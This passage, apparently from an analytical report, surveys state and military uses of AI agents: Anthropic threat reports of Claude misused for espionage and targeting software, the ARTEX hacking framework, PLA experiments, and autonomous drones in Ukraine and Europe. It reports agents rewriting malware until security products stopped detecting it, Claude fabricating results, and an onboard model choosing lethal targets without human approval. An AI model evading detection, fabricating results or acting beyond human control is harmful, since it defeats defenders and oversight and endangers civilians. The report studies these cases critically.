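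Anthropic also could see only what the group did with Claude. If people planned, built tools or checked results elsewhere, the estimate leaves out that work, and AI's true share of the work is lower.

Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. In it, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, praised Anthropic's disclosure but asked how the company had noticed the attack and identified the group behind it, and which organisations were on the list. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

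Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave Mint an example of what they typed: "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" A false password only wastes a few minutes of a spy's time, but an agent ordered to disable machines could make a similar mistake and disable the wrong one before anyone checked.

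### GTG-20006: Russian espionage in 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a longer operation. The report linked the group behind it, GTG-20006, to Russian espionage and to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system.

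The agents took over work that usually slows spies down. Some monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware, and when one had, agents rewrote the malware and retested it until no product flagged it. Others set up and sent deceptive emails, watched for victims who responded and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People set the targets, reviewed what the agents took and refined the instructions when a workflow needed changing. An assigned objective such as "stay undetected" suits an agent well, because it can tell clearly from a detection report whether it has succeeded.

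Part of the attribution has outside support. The group redirected guests' traffic on hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach people connected with Ukraine, and Microsoft (2026) separately traced that campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's finding doesn't confirm or contradict Anthropic's account of how much the agents did, and Anthropic gives no percentage for their share.

### ARTEX and the spread of ready-made agents

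GTG-1002 had to build its own software, but later groups could download ARTEX, which appeared free online in July 2026. An operator sets a goal, and ARTEX's agents plan and carry out the attack. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that by November Microsoft had seen several Chinese and North Korean state groups using it. Microsoft's evidence doesn't depend on what Anthropic can see of Claude accounts, so it strengthens the case that state hackers use agents.

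It is less clear how much ARTEX adds. In October a group aligned with the Chinese state tried to enter the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, and some of its attacks gained high-level access in under three hours. But all 151,000 of its automated password guesses failed, and it got in using stolen credentials from ConnectWise, an IT company. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the sweep went through organisations in sorted order, which suggested "a script working from a target list", a method hackers have used for decades.

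On 4 December The New York Times reported that China-linked hackers were suspected of using ARTEX to breach American government systems, including some at the CIA and FBI. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that an FBI alert in November had described ARTEX but had not connected it to those breaches or to China. China denies involvement.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", because they generate heavy traffic that defenders can notice. It warns that later tools may be quieter. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, predicts that agents will become much harder to detect than earlier hacking tools. ECHOTRIBBLE's documents include a request for these quieter tools.

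### When hacking counts as an attack

The law of war uses "attack" more narrowly than news stories, which call any break-in a cyberattack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Under the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study by international lawyers, a cyber operation can count as violence because of its effects. In an armed conflict, it is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Opening a dam's gates by computer to flood a town would qualify, but copying a ministry's email would not. The thefts described for GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were therefore espionage, however much of the work the agents did.

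Lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack under the laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes operations designed to disable a computer even if nothing breaks, while some governments require physical damage. Lawyers also disagree about whether deleting data damages an "object". ECHOTRIBBLE's definition of neutralising covers permanent disabling, temporary disabling and deletion, so the same agent might carry out an attack on one machine and an operation that falls short of one on the next. If an operation counts as an attack, the attacker must verify that the target is military and weigh the expected harm to civilians.

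An agent may use nearly the same steps to spy on a system as to damage it. With full access to a database, it can copy or erase the data with a short command. Stolen information can also help a military plan a physical strike, for example by showing where a drone maker keeps its stock.

### The cyber exclusion in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has excluded cyber capabilities since its first version in 2012, and the latest published version, from 2023, still does.

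The directive requires special testing and, with some exceptions, approval by senior officials for a drone that selects and destroys an electrical substation without an operator. It does not cover an agent that selects the same substation and shuts it down through its control computers, even if both attacks would cut power to the same hospital. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE could therefore reach operators without the directive's review, and the directive would not require its designers to leave room for human judgement.

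The law of war and other military rules still apply. Novotny relied on them when Axios asked about the risk to civilians, saying that a team training a model to hack a country would know "going in about hospitals, schools and so on". That knowledge depends on accurate records, and the American databases used before the strike on Minab still listed a school as a military facility.

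## What is known about Chinese military experiments?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has asked companies for language models to help with intelligence, hacking and commanding drones. Chinese researchers have also reported tests in which such models advised officers or directed a drone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tenders, research papers and press summaries of papers, and none of it shows how well a system works in the field. Anthropic has also reported that Chinese operators used its model Claude for the GTG-1002 hacking campaign and later to build targeting software.

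### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The PLA publishes some of its requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

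The figure of 9,000 includes virtual-reality equipment, data collection and much else, so it is not a count of language models. CSET withheld references to the individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

Later tenders name the model. Most often it is one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run on their own computers. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give these examples:

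| Date | What the PLA asked for | Advice or action? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber range (a practice network for hackers) that works with DeepSeek and offers "intelligent attack" | Action, but on a practice network |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen models | Neither; this is research |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | Advice |
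| Not given | A DeepSeek-enabled command system for a cluster of uncrewed vehicles | Action, if the vehicles carry out its orders |

The last request resembles the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge. A tender shows only what a unit wanted, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents they studied don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

Contract awards are somewhat better evidence. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens of notices in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the contracts, but one of the biggest winners sold the PLA and other defence bodies AI hardware, which is not itself an agent. The platform that carries the notices posts about 25,000 a day, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices in six months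 would be about one in 45,000. Secret purchases would not appear there.

Reuters reviewed tenders, patents and papers for an article that The Jerusalem Post published in October 2025. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. They described a patent filing from Beihang University, which specialises in military aviation, for using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against other drones and light aircraft. They could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

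In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it says runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. The unveiling was at best a demonstration. Conventional software probably does the driving, as in most drone designs, and it is unclear from the public account what the language model does.

As far as anyone has shown, much of China's work on drone swarms involves no language model, though people often cite it as evidence about language-model agents. In one patented simulation, described in Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, researchers trained five defending drones to pick targets the way hawks choose prey, and the drones destroyed all five opponents in 5.3 seconds. In March 2026, state television showed a truck-launched swarm system called Atlas.

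### Four experiments

ChatBIT is an early Chinese military language model with a usable public description. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that it was built by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which the American company Meta gives away, and trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions. People asked the questions and would have decided what to do with the answers. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this.

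The most quoted result comes from a team led by Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University. The team used DeepSeek to produce 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and said that human commanders would need 48 hours, according to Defense Mirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025). Reuters could not verify the team's claim.

Each "scenario" here is probably very small. To produce 10,000 in 48 hours, people would have to finish one every 17 seconds, which is too little time to place two armies on a map. The software would take about five thousandths of a second for each. Most likely, the model wrote a template and ordinary software varied the terrain, forces and other settings. The results could be useful for training or for testing a plan against many conditions, but they would not be 10,000 carefully considered plans, and the speed doesn't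 show whether any of the scenarios were realistic.

Another experiment moved from advice to action. The Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University built a language model that can command a drone to attack the radar or communications of enemy aircraft with electronic weapons. The South China Morning Post reported that it made better air-combat decisions than experienced human experts and than reinforcement learning alone, a method in which software learns by trial and error. The Decoder summarises how it works:

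1. Software trained by reinforcement learning analyses the drone's sensor data.
2. The system turns that analysis into numbers and then into ordinary language.
3. The language model reads the description and decides what to do.
4. Other software turns the decision into control commands for the drone.

The system reportedly repeats this loop up to ten times a second, which is surprisingly fast. The small onboard computers described earlier took 0.03 to 0.11 seconds per token, so a model running on one could produce at most three tokens in a tenth of a second. Either the Chinese team used much faster hardware, or the model chose from a very short list of commands, or the reinforcement-learning software made most of the quick decisions. How much the language model contributes depends on which explanation is right. At ten actions a second, an operator would have no time to approve each one and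 could at most supervise the system.

The fourth experiment tested a language model as an assistant to an officer. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, compared its "digital chief of staff" with five officers, who averaged 12 years' service, in a simulated beach landing. CW Pakistan describes software that combines incoming reports, filters out irrelevant information, and identifies real dangers and missing information for the commander, who makes the decisions.

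Secondhand accounts disagree about the main result, "43% faster". The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* reports that the AI made decisions 43% faster than experienced commanders. A Russian summary, Агеев's *Китайский военный ИИ во время испытаний превзошел реальных командиров*, describes human commanders acting 43% faster than before because of the AI's help. Only the second version fits a system that leaves the decision to the officer. Even then, the figure is ambiguous, because a ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes if the time fell by 43% and about 7 minutes if the pace rose by 43%.

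The model was also over 90% accurate at identifying relevant information. If 50 facts mattered in a landing and the model found 90% of them, it would miss five, which could include a minefield. The South China Morning Post's article, copied in 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, opens by reporting that the military has "reportedly deployed" the system with battalion commanders, but then describes a simulation. This was a small laboratory test with five officers, and there is no sign that a real unit has used the system.

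### How far to trust these accounts

English readers learned about the drone and the chief of staff mainly from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and later coverage largely repeats its reports. In January 2024, the newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to a commercial model from Baidu, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the Chinese paper and argued that it described no military AI, no experiment on Baidu's model and no link to the PLA. The stories about the drone and the chief of staff may still be right, but none should count as evidence of a measured test until someone has checked the original paper.

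The papers also need checking. The American intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well the tools work, and that PLA authors don't necessarily represent official policy.

Criticism from inside the PLA is more informative than praise because the critics have less to gain from it. Cheung and Lau found experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy who thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small vehicles. They preferred DeepSeek's V3, which they considered more compact, but noted that it sometimes gave risky tactical advice, including over-aggressive target assignments. Other defence researchers complained of uneven delays, results they could not reproduce on a strained network, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. The size comparison is doubtful, because R1 and V3, as DeepSeek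 published them, both have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a small drone. The experts may have had a cut-down version in mind.

A PLA unit cannot send classified material to an American company's servers. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a Reuters story from July 2026, describes how researchers in Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, trained a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained the Chinese model on the summaries. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on this technique, known as distillation. A distilled model learns selected skills from the larger model but may not keep the larger model's safety training, and the American company can't see what the new model is used for.

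### GTG-17002: targeting software built with Claude

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a project that also combined an American model with a private one. An actor in China, whom Anthropic calls GTG-17002, used Claude's chat, coding and agent tools to build a Chinese-language software suite of about 16 modules. The suite was designed for electronic warfare (detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications) and suppressing air defences. The actor developed 12 versions of it.

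Claude helped with almost every layer, from the physics of radar detection and jamming to the user interface. It also drafted targeting instructions and produced a module that analysed the enemy's vulnerabilities. A planner using the finished suite would enter an opponent's radars, missile sites, command posts and communications nodes. The software would calculate what each radar could detect and how well jamming would work against it. It would also rank the targets by value and vulnerability, identify which to suppress first, and assign jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. The suite also modelled the areas that air-defence missiles such as the American Patriot and THAAD could cover.

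Partway through the project, the actor changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, major air bases, a regional headquarters, and batteries of Patriot missiles and Taiwan's own Tien Kung air-defence missiles. Users see the default scenario when they open the program, so the change is good evidence of what the actor had in mind. It is not evidence of a planned operation, because Taiwan is also the obvious example for anyone in China who wants to show such software to a military customer.

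The suite is designed for decision support. It ranks and schedules, and nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that it could launch an aircraft or switch on a jammer. However, the actor also ran another language model on an internal network and connected the suite to it as a tool. A model connected this way could act as a planning agent by running the jamming calculation, reading the result, reordering the targets and trying again. It is unknown whether the actor ever used the model this way.

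Anthropic concluded that the actor was a researcher in China's defence industry. It based this on account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards, which linked the actor to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders can't verify the attribution. A link to the academy doesn't show that the academy ordered the work or that any unit received it.

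As with GTG-1002, Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, which was a lot in this case because the actor used Claude to design and revise the software. Anthropic could not see what the self-hosted model received or answered, what data about Taiwan's radars the actor later loaded, or whether anyone compared the results with real equipment. It published counts of the weapon systems that came up most in the conversations, but cautioned that these show what interested the actor, not what the actor achieved. There is also no measure of how long the work would have taken without Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the actor presumably still has every version of the software it had already saved.

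The same report describes two smaller Chinese cases. One actor used Claude to draft a specification for aiming and timing weapons against torpedoes, and to write parts of the software for it. Claude also produced a proposal of more than 200 pages, criticising each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Anthropic thinks the proposal was meant for the Chinese navy but could not tie it to a particular organisation. The other actor used Claude to compile briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. Together with GTG-17002, these cases are stronger evidence than a tender that people in China's defence sector use language models for military work, though Anthropic found these cases only because the actors chose an American model.

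### Human control and party control

Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping human control over weapons, Reuters noted in its 2025 investigation. China's 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks gives more detail, separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics: it is lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

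If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon qualifies. A drone that picks its own targets but accepts a cancel command, for example, would not. On this reading, China's position permits most of what appears in the tenders, so its purchases are largely consistent with its stated policy. They are less consistent if the promise of human control means that a person should understand and choose each attack.

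Chinese military writers disagree about how much to delegate. The Wall Street Journal's report in the Hindustan Times quotes an analyst who sees a "growing consensus" among them that autonomous systems could outperform humans in specific tactical missions. Autonomy appeals partly because of doubts about the PLA's own personnel, who have not fought a war since the late 1970s. Probasco and colleagues likewise think decision-support software is especially important to the PLA because it could compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. In November 2026, writers in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, argued that drone warfare had become too fast for the chain of command, and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software. American analysts doubted that the Communist Party would let junior officers make more decisions themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's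 Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

Some people expect the Communist Party's control of the armed forces to limit machines as well. The South China Morning Post reported that Jia Chenxing's team gave an AI commander supreme command in computer war games. The system was not reported to be a language model. Researchers confined it to the laboratory, in keeping with the principle that "the Party commands the gun". They built it because senior officers have too little time for many simulations, according to *WORLD’S FIRST AI MILITARY COMMANDER DEVELOPED AND CONFINED IN A CHINESE LAB*, casawi.eu's repost of the article.

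Party control of the armed forces differs from human control of a weapon. The party wants the armed forces to do what the leadership has decided. If leaders distrust their officers, they might prefer software that follows headquarters' instructions exactly to an officer who uses their own judgement. The chain of command would then stay intact, but the person closest to the target would have less influence over the attack.

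American officials put more weight on China's capabilities than on its promises. The Pentagon's annual report on China, covered by DefenseScoop (2025), lists PLA tasks that language models would suit: writing code for cyber operations, answering decision-makers' questions and tailoring propaganda. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in April 2026 that China's military already uses AI to increase its combat power (The Washington Times, 2026). He was speaking about AI in general, and as a commander he has reason to plan for the worst. Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but they recommend continued talks on decision-support systems, because bad advice from these systems to either side in a crisis could lead to escalation.

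Cheung and Lau found that PLA authors who support DeepSeek also want oversight that preserves human authority. Writers in the same literature value DeepSeek partly because it could run on a drone or boat that has lost its radio link to jamming. China's working paper requires that an acceptable weapon can be suspended at any time. A vehicle that has lost its link could not meet this requirement unless it stopped by itself when the link failed.

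## What is known about Russia, Ukraine and Europe?

The most direct public record of a language model meant to choose lethal action comes from a Russia-based team that Anthropic calls GTG-27005. The team tested its drone software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but no public evidence shows that anyone has used it in battle. Other drones have reportedly picked their own targets in the war in Ukraine and in a Swedish demonstration, but the evidence suggests they used image recognition, not language models.

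### GTG-27005: a drone swarm with an onboard language model

Anthropic described the project, which the team called DronDoc or Serafim, in its September 2026 threat report. From mid-May 2026, the team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write software for a swarm of small explosive drones. Claude wrote and tested the code but was not meant to run on the drones. A separate, much smaller language model on each drone would control whether it attacked, observed or returned to base.

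Besides that small model, the software included a shared memory and a coordination program, both meant to keep the swarm working when something failed. One module located opposing drone operators from their radio links, and another listened for sounds. A guidance program used the camera to steer the drone into its target and gave the command to detonate.

According to Anthropic, the onboard model could select targets, including a "person" class, and order detonation without a human in the loop. The published account doesn't show exactly how the parts shared this work. Most likely, an image classifier labelled what the camera saw, the language model picked one of the three behaviours, and the guidance program did the steering. In that design, the language model would decide whether to attack, and the classifier's labels would strongly influence who was attacked.

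A small onboard model could probably give such a short answer fast enough to start an attack, but not fast enough to steer one. Ordinary code can also choose between three behaviours, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the team wanted a language model for the choice.

The classifier may have been the more dangerous part. The team trained it on combat footage from Ukraine and sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems on the friendly list, according to The Insider's summary of the case. That might work for a tank with a distinctive shape, but it would work much less well for a person on foot in muddy clothes. Anthropic mentions no category for civilians or for wounded or surrendering soldiers. If the software had only these two labels, it would have to classify every civilian it detected as enemy or friendly.

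The team ran software-in-the-loop simulations, in which the drone's code runs on an ordinary computer and flies a simulated aircraft, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which the code runs on real boards that exchange signals with a simulation. They loaded low-level code onto development boards, set up single-board computers and connected them to a simulated environment over a mesh network, in which each device can pass on messages for the others. Such tests can show that a program is too slow for its board, but not how the drone would treat a person trying to surrender.

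Anthropic reports no flights, strikes or error rates. The same report describes a separate case in which a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, so Anthropic would probably have mentioned drone flights if it had seen signs of any. The team's demonstrations repeatedly used the same point in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the target. This shows which war the developers had in mind, but not that a drone ever flew there.

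Anthropic judged the developers to be a small freelance team that did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. It linked nine accounts to the team and saw weapons work on one of them and only ordinary freelance jobs on the other eight. It also found ties to a regional university. The developers said they had funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that The Insider compares to DARPA. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for customers have reason to exaggerate their connections.

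The case is therefore evidence of intent and partial development. It is more specific evidence than a tender, because Anthropic could see the software being developed. It also suggests that people no longer need a state programme to attempt this, although a working swarm would need much more than code.

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group described earlier, used agents for hacking. In another Russian case in the report, agents were used for purchasing. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau combined Claude with agents that operate a web browser. The agents searched online marketplaces for prices and suppliers, covering roughly 40 items per tender, and copied the results into other office software. The manager also used Claude to plan purchases of European goods through China and Hong Kong to evade trade controls. This procurement work does not involve choosing targets,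 but it can help supply parts for weapons that do so.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. In August, The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them and chosen its final target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts could read the data on one computer because it was unencrypted. They found terrain images that could keep the drone on course and code that listed the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

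The missing antennas show that nobody was steering, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The list of objects is better evidence that software made the last choice. All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who are on one side of the war, but the reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

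Investigators think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked out the propane tanks. The Insider adds that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. On this account, the software did not target the people who died.

The published evidence also doesn't settle how much the software decided. If the operator chose the petrol station as the target, the software only chose which part to hit, and the drone might still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. If the software would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was choosing targets. In either case, nobody could have called the drone back when a student walked into view.

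Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Both claims concern only Russia, as a Ukrainian test had reportedly killed soldiers in this way about two years earlier.

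### Image recognition or a language model?

These accounts give no evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drone used a language model. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes the technology as computer vision, which developers train on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". The terrain images and the list of objects fit that description. Evidence of a language model would be a file containing the model itself, written instructions for it, or a log of its replies.

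The presence of a Jetson Orin computer doesn't establish which type of software was used, because a board of this kind can run either. The computer is also common in Russian weapons. Ukrainian intelligence had earlier described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses the same family of computer to compare its camera view with stored photographs of the ground. This helps it navigate when Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite signals. In August 2026, Ukraine reported finding a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile.

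Image recognition is enough for this sort of attack. The software needs to find an object, give it a label and a confidence score, and pass its position to the flight controls. It doesn't need to interpret an order or give reasons for its output. A language model would be useful if the order were more complicated, such as "hit the tanks unless there are people at the pumps". An image system can follow that rule too, but only if a programmer has written it in advance.

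### Autonomy in the last stretch of flight

Most of the autonomy in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones is more limited. An operator picks the target on a screen, and image-recognition software follows it for the final part of the flight. Meduza reports that this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in attacks until now.

The feature is a response to jamming. Suppose an operator marks a vehicle when the drone is 500 metres away from it, and the radio link then fails. At 25 metres per second, the drone has 20 seconds left to fly. It would probably miss without the software, which lets it finish the attack. Because a person picked the specific vehicle, the drone counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although the operator can no longer cancel the attack if children appear beside the vehicle.

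Ukraine has also tried letting drones choose their own targets. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed a test near Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test, and the account comes from a company that makes such drones. If the account is accurate, these drones were far less constrained than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because their operator had not chosen even a building.

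Ukraine's rules prohibited fully autonomous targeting at the final stage when that account appeared in June 2026. But in August, Meduza quoted former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. This is hard to reconcile with the prohibition unless tests are exempt or the rules have changed. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean tests.

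The introduction to Gordon (2026), *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, cites reporting that Ukraine had considered a larger plan to send around 1,000 autonomous drones a night to close Moscow's airports. Ukraine has apparently not carried it out. The drones would compare stored aerial maps with their camera view and dive at whatever resembled the target. This is again image matching, which needs no language model.

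### Language models in Ukraine's command software

DELTA, Ukraine's main battle-management software, has more than 200,000 military users. Its clearest known use of something like a language model is only a help assistant. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* describes a tool that answers questions about how the software works, such as how to build a route, with instructions and pictures. The tool is probably a language model, because it answers questions put in ordinary words, but the ministry doesn't name the technology.

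The assistant uses only approved material and runs inside DELTA's secure environment. According to the ministry, it handles about a quarter of the questions that users submit through the web page, and requests to human support staff through that channel have fallen by about 27%. These figures come from real use, but they measure the help desk's workload rather than the accuracy of the answers. The assistant explains how to draw a route, but the ministry hasn't described it as advising which route to take or acting for the user.

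DELTA's targeting-related AI is separate software that detects and labels Russian equipment in images and video. The ministry says AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching such material for targets. That figure doesn't measure how often the software misses vehicles or labels tractors as tanks.

NATO is adding another model to DELTA. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) explains that Talia Beech first built it to study where endangered birds gather and how many there are. It now analyses the movements of Russian forces in the same way, looking for patterns in large groups instead of following individuals. In June 2026 it was still being connected. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал also reports two models that Ukraine developed with NATO, one to predict drone attacks and the other to plan artillery operations. The first was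 ready for integration, while the second was still being tested. The descriptions don't identify any of the three as language models.

Marichka may be closer to the American planning tools. Amir (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* that Ukraine built the system itself to cut battle planning to minutes, and that it competes for work Palantir's software still does. It is uncertain whether Marichka contains a language model, and the promise of faster planning is not evidence that the plans are good. Ukraine's defence AI chief has said that the advantage will go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" (quoted in Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). Such a system would provide decision support, which it could do with or without a language model.

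*Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Germany will adapt DELTA for its own forces and help develop new features but will not get Ukraine's combat data. The German version may therefore perform differently from the Ukrainian one, particularly in features that depend on examples from the war.

### A British swarm that waited for permission

On 28 April 2026, a group of companies led by Applied Intuition UK flew eight quadcopters as a swarm near Usk, in Wales. The work is part of Software Defined Swarms, a mostly classified programme run by the British Ministry of Defence. Applied Intuition UK's American parent company is an entrant in the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge.

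RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays a report in The Telegraph, reports that two drones on the mission scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for a column of armoured vehicles. The swarm found the targets, a human operator gave permission to attack, and the drones carried out a simulated bombing, so the operator was in the loop. If the operator saw the column and approved an attack on it, a person also selected a specific group of targets, although the drones had found the group and may have divided the vehicles among themselves.

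The aim was for one person to supervise many drones, but in this demonstration a pilot stood by for each of the eight. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was a safety requirement for the day. Because of this sensible precaution, the event didn't show how well one person could have managed alone. The company has made more than 200 test flights, but neither account includes a count of how often a pilot had to take over, which would be much more useful than that total.

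The accounts of the British swarm mention AI but not a language model, even though the parent company's American bid included one from OpenAI. The word "swarm" also doesn't imply much independence. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that current swarms are mostly a way for one operator to control several vehicles, and that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. British, American and Australian soldiers tried similar tactics on Salisbury Plain during the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes drones there as "autonomously picking out targets" in woodland, which could mean only that the drones found them.

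### ALMA: a Swedish drone that ranked its targets

In a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, by contrast, a drone chose a target and attacked it without a person's approval. The weapon came from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme for cheap loitering munitions, which are drones that search an area before they attack. The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone detected several targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and finished the mission in under 320 seconds.

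People set the drone's limits beforehand. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. Someone pressed a button to start it, and a pilot was on the loop, ready to take over, but it could also complete the mission without communications.

In Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company explains how such a system works, using what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate test at −18°C on a different drone. The process has five parts:

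1. A small image-recognition model called YOLOv8 Nano finds vehicles in the camera picture 30 times a second and labels them.
2. The software estimates where each vehicle is from how large it looks.
3. A scoring formula ranks the vehicles.
4. If the best target disappears from view, the drone flies to where it last saw it.
5. When the target reappears, a conventional controller steers towards it, making 30 to 50 corrections a second.

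The estimated distance to a vehicle is *f × W / w*, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *W* is the vehicle's real length and *w* is its length in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 7-metre vehicle that covers 35 pixels is 200 metres away. Single estimates in Scaleout's tests were off by 0.5% to 5%, or up to 10 metres at that range, but combining many of them reduced the error to one or two metres.

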